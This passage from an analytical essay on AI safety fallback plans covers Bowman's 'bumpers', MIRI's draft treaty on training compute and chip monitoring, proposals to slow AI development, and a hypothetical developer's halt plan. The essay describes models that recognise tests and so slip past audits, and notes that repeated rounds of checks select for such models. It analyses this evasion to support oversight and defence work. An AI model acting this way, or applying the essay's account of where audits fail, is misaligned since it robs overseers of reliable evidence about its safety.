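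This calculation assumes that the checks stay equally effective, but Bowman warns that each round also selects for models that can evade them. He thinks developers could plausibly go through thousands of rounds safely if their checks are excellent and varied, but a handful might be too many with only two or three checks and some bad luck. The checks can also share a weakness. For example, a model that recognises tests could pass several kinds of behavioural audit, so six checks may give much less protection than six independent ones would.

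Bowman proposes that researchers who know all the checks try to build a misaligned model that gets past them. If they succeed, the developers learn what to repair. If they fail, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

He also limits the plan to early systems. He expects its main assumptions to start failing once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning, and hopes that automated researchers will be able to help by then. Bumpers are therefore a fallback for missing theory, but they offer much less if automated research fails. They also depend on competition leaving developers enough time to retrain a model as often as the warning signs require.

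### What different amounts of time allow

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's Plans A to D sorted actions by how much political will and lead time there is. This is useful for preparing because an action that makes sense with years to spare can be pointless with only a few weeks.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, it could gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country's developers would likely catch up in a couple of years.

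The longest delay is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group also calls its recommendation "Plan A", but it is separate from Greenblatt's.

| Who slows down | Time gained | What developers could do with it |
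|---|---|---|
| One company, as Anthropic did in November 2026 | Six weeks | Repair security, repeat some audits |
| The United States alone | About six months | Retrain a model, have outsiders audit it |
| The United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere | A couple of years | Develop and test new audit methods |
| Governments in a verified agreement | Ten years | Build new fields of research and new institutions |

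The examples in the last column are only illustrations. Sorting actions this way gives a developer something to do even when its preferred plan is impossible, unlike a plan with a single way to succeed. But somebody has to judge how much time there is. A company that underestimates its lead can justify the least demanding plan, so it should get an outside estimate as well as its own.

*AI 2040* is the most ambitious of these proposals. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it as a verified deal between the United States and China, with buying time as one of its four principles. Kokotajlo thinks a loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues, because progress would be too fast and the AI's work too complex for people to understand. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers say people can't prevent superintelligence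 but can delay it until the world is ready. Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster AI development and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

The scenario may leave governments too little time to agree. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if they do nothing, but by November 2026 the same group thought AI this capable could well arrive before 2028.

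### How MIRI gave up waiting for a breakthrough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the agreement that Scher and colleagues describe, is a rare example of an organisation that decided its own breakthrough would come too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

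In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began a new research programme that put more emphasis on engineering. By December 2020 its leaders no longer had enough hope in the programme to keep it as the main effort, and Nate Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

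MIRI turned to policy because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians took the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than it had expected (MIRI, 2024). It still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reports that the institute hoped governments would hold back frontier AI for a very long time. It had started a two-person team for technical work on governance and planned to expand it to five to eight people.

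Some people inside and outside the institute disagreed. Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research, thought research was its greater strength in the longer term. She expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years. One reader pointed out that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, so their failure was weak evidence that nobody could solve it. That is a fair objection to giving up on the research, but it isn't a reason to expect a solution by a particular date.

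If governments would not agree to stop, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later. The switch would then be ready before there was the political will to use it.

### The draft agreement

MIRI published its draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence until people can do it safely, possibly for decades. The main limits apply to the number of calculations in a training run:

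| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical AI |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its most powerful group, and Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the level of the leading models of August 2025. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

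To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites. The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small hidden cluster would be slow. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

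Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure whether agencies could locate sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. To find the smallest sites, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. Smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which makes it harder for each side to trust the other's list.

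The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues dislike doing this, but argue that a limit on computing power alone would stop working. Each year, developers have needed about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computing power, and eventually ordinary computers might be enough to build dangerous AI. Inspectors would check that researchers were not working on banned subjects.

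### Whether automated research makes a short pause enough

Scher and colleagues argue against relying on AI systems to complete the alignment research during a short halt, which some people think would make a long one unnecessary. They allow that this might work if developers had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. The first AI systems to do this research may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The early systems might also be misaligned, and people might not be able to get useful work out of them safely.

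Since nobody knows how long the research will take, the draft provides for a halt that could last decades. World leaders could end a long halt early if the research went well, but extending a short one would mean negotiating again under pressure. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but a halt would also give governments time to deal with other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

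Scher and colleagues claim that alignment research has made little progress. Anthropic's 2026 experiments weaken that claim, because agents can now make progress on problems where results can be scored. But the experiments don't show that agents can judge whether a superintelligence is safe, which someone would need to know before ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until the field has had years of success at solving alignment problems and agrees that its methods work. Those conditions are sensible but vague, and they would need a precise test, as any other breakthrough would.

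### Whether the agreement could arrive in time

Inspectors can count chips and calculations, so compliance would be easier to recognise than a solution to alignment. Timing is the larger problem, because Scher and colleagues admitted that the political will did not exist.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests a gradual path. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Then they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and other countries would join. MIRI argues that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a crisis.

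Arms control has usually been slow. The first START treaty on nuclear weapons, signed in 1991, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the United States and China began talks in January 2027 and finished within a year, countries would have until about May 2028 to move their chips. That deadline is more than a year after the earliest date Anthropic gives for automating the work of top research teams.

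The draft may also be less effective than when MIRI wrote it. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone had an AI that could do much of AI research, because such a system could keep finding more efficient methods even without large training runs. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research. At the usual rate of progress, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also now achieve what took about three times as much compute a year earlier. The coalition's technical body could lower the limit, but either superpower could block a lasting change.

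Either could also leave with 12 months' notice, though it would have to give up or disable its AI chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its facilities. Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. A threat of force may deter a government that fears superintelligence, but it adds a risk of war with one that doesn't.

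The agreement to halt is itself a breakthrough that has not happened yet. But it does not need alignment to be easy, so it would fail for different reasons than bumpers would. Governments can also start preparing before they agree to any halt, by tracking chips, training inspectors and opening a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

### Proposals to control the pace

*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, compared such a slowdown to arms control and said it might be imperative but would be difficult to achieve.

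In September, Dario Amodei asked for AI progress to slow immediately. *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we owe it to humanity to try". Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast and that developers would have to use the extra time wisely. His November essay proposes principles for AI legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

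On 19 October, Anthropic added to its roadmap a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027. Its existing proposals focus on blocking or deterring the release of dangerous systems. The company now thinks governments may also need to target the speed of development, because automated research could advance AI faster than safety work or regulation can keep up. It has promised to either publish a proposal or explain why it didn't, so it can meet the deadline without proposing any limit. A separate proposal, on how governments can help outside evaluators work inside AI companies, is due on 15 December 2026.

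As of early December, nobody outside the company knows what the framework would limit or who would enforce it, so it fails the first of the five questions. The timing is good because the White House's Super Intelligence Force is due to finish its own 120-day process a month later.

One way to control the speed of AI development is to make developers wait before they use a new model to build the next. Suppose a company produces a new model every 75 days, roughly Anthropic's rate of release in 2026, and has to finish each one before starting the next. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 89 days and slow progress by about 16%. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei recommended would slow it by 44% to 55%. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

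OpenAI's September proposal would have developers slow down only when their safety documents were not ready. The delay would then depend on the state of the safety research, but the plan works only if someone is willing to reject a weak document.

### Objections to having a fallback

Competition is probably the most common reason to abandon a fallback. The actions companies took in 2026, such as OpenAI's two-week suspension and Anthropic's training delay, were mostly short or required little sacrifice. In April, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic withheld the release of Mythos Preview, a model capable of finding more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities. None of these actions required a company to stop competing.

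A company risks less by promising to stop only if its rivals also stop. But until they agree, it can keep that promise without stopping, so the promise achieves nothing. A more useful plan is for companies to agree on the same trigger for stopping and let outsiders decide when a developer has reached it. Each company then has fewer chances to change its mind when it has more to lose by stopping.

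A fallback might also weaken the main plan, as the promise of carbon removal may have weakened efforts to cut emissions. This is more likely if the fallback looks easy. A pause looks difficult, and the prospect of one pushed Anthropic staff to build the classifiers in time. Working on a fallback may also draw talent from research, as MIRI's turn to policy took attention away from it. A larger developer can avoid much of this conflict, because planning a halt mostly requires lawyers, security engineers and contract managers rather than the machine learning researchers needed for alignment.

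Another objection is that computing power would pile up during a pause and then allow a sudden jump. Suppose a three-year halt stops large training runs, but the world's stock of chips doubles every year and developers need a third as much computing power each year for the same result. When the halt ends, a developer could use the equivalent of 216 times as much computing power as before:

2³ × 3³ = 8 × 27 = 216

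Without a halt, developers would also reach that level, but through several generations of models, and they could learn from the faults in each. They would miss those warnings if they jumped straight to that level after a halt.

MIRI's draft partly addresses this by restricting research. If the restriction worked perfectly, the jump would shrink from 216-fold to 8-fold. Countries could also limit chip production, and the coalition could raise the ceiling on training in small steps instead of removing it all at once.

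Scher and colleagues discuss the related danger that a country could break the agreement and quickly build superintelligence with the chips it already has. Decommissioning the chips and the chip factories might make that take a decade or more. Their plan keeps both so that people can continue using existing AI, and relies on inspections and enforcement to prevent a breakout. This makes the agreement easier to accept but leaves less time to respond if a country cheats.

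### A worked example

A hypothetical developer called Alder plans to start training its next model, Alder 5, on 1 September 2027. Its directors think Alder 5 might be able to do all of the company's research, so they treat that date as their deadline. The breakthrough they are waiting for is an audit good enough to catch serious faults in such a model.

They define the test in advance. Outside auditors receive 40 copies of the current model, Alder 4, without knowing that 20 of them contain planted faults. The auditors must identify at least 18 of the 20 and raise no more than one false alarm. Alder then prepares the following fallback:

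| Date in 2027 | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | None | The board publishes the plan and appoints three outsiders to a panel. Alder's data-centre contract requires the panel's signature for any run larger than Alder 4's. |
| 1 March | None | Alder rehearses a halt. It stops a training run for 48 hours and restarts it from a saved copy. |
| 1 April | A trial audit finds fewer than 12 faults, or Alder's agents complete 60% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided | Alder moves a fifth of its research chips to safety work and asks its rivals to adopt the same audit. |
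| 1 July | The main audit misses its target | The panel withholds its signature. Alder keeps selling its existing models, continues safety research and sends the results to American and European officials. |
| 1 October, then every three months | The halt is still in force | Auditors repeat the test with new faults. The panel signs only if they pass. |
| Any date after a pass | An incident reveals a serious fault that the audit missed | The pass lapses, and Alder stops the larger run within 24 hours. |

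The 60% trigger in April is meant to show that automated research is close. OpenAI's agents had reached about 35% by October 2026. Moving chips to safety work is easy to reverse, so a false alarm would do Alder little harm.

The July halt would cost much more. If Alder expects its new model to bring in $300 million a month, a nine-month delay would cost $2.7 billion, so the company arranges credit for that amount in January. If the audit still fails after the delay, Alder has to rely on income from its older models and may fall behind the leading companies. Directors who wouldn't accept this should say so in January, while there is time to find another fallback.

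Alder's halt can't stop a rival, and an agreement with rivals could fail because of the same commercial pressure that would tempt Alder to resume. Sending the failed audit to officials gives Alder a backup that depends on different people. The audit is also better evidence for governments than a developer's statement that it is worried, because it shows that a team of experts missed many of 20 known faults.

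The most dangerous outcome is an audit that passes by mistake. Even if the auditors find 18 of the 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could be as low as about 70%, and real faults may be harder to find. Alder's last trigger helps only if the first incident is small enough to survive. The panel also limits Alder 5 to three times the computing power of Alder 4, so that if the audit has missed something, people are more likely to discover it in a model they can still shut down.
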